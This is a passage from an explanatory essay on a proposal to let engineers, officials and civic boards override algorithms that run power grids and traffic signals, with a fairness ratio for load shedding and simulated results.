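All of these rules give the power to intervene to someone inside the company or to a regulator. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes extending it to the city and its residents. An engineer on duty could stop an algorithm for up to four hours if there were immediate danger. A municipal official could suspend it for up to 72 hours if it treated some groups much worse than others, and a civic board with community members could do so for up to 30 days if the harm persisted. Each would switch the system to a fallback that engineers had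 tested beforehand, since simply turning off the software that runs a grid could do more harm than leaving it on.

For power cuts, the test of unequal treatment is a ratio:

D = (energy cut from the protected group / its normal demand) / (energy cut from everyone else / their normal demand)

When D is 1, both groups lose the same share of their supply. Mushkani suggests acting when D reaches 1.2 but leaves the actual threshold to each city. The fallback rotates the cuts, limits how much more one group can lose than another, and spares loads such as clinics and elevators.

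Mushkani tested this on one simulated day with a fixed shortage. The protected group consisted of customers with medical or accessibility needs:

| | Cut from protected customers (MWh) | Cut from others (MWh) | Total (MWh) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 49.72 | 26.78 | 76.51 | 5.61 |
| With the override | 14.22 | 62.29 | 76.51 | 0.69 |

These figures imply that the protected customers used about a quarter of the electricity. They bore 65 percent of the cuts under the original program, and the override reduced that to 19 percent without increasing the total. In Mushkani's simulation of traffic signals, a similar override shortened the typical pedestrian's wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and delayed the average vehicle by 6 seconds.

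The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice. Mushkani used invented data and set costs in the original program that disadvantaged the protected group, so there was a lot of unfairness to remove. On a real network, moving a cut from one district to another can also increase the total cut, as it would have near the bottleneck in New Orleans. The simulation leaves out this effect because it holds the total constant.

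No resident or official overrides anything in the simulation either. The software calculates D and switches to the fallback by itself when D passes the threshold. This trigger rule is useful because it can work in the middle of the night without anyone convening a board. The people in Mushkani's scheme contribute beforehand, by deciding whom to protect and how much inequality to tolerate, and afterwards, by reviewing what happened.

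A civic board would be too slow for a frequency emergency, and it could not lawfully tell a utility to ignore an order to shed load. But it could affect who loses power in a long shortage. In Texas the cuts lasted nearly three days, long enough for someone outside the control room to ask why the same streets were still dark and have the next rotation start elsewhere.
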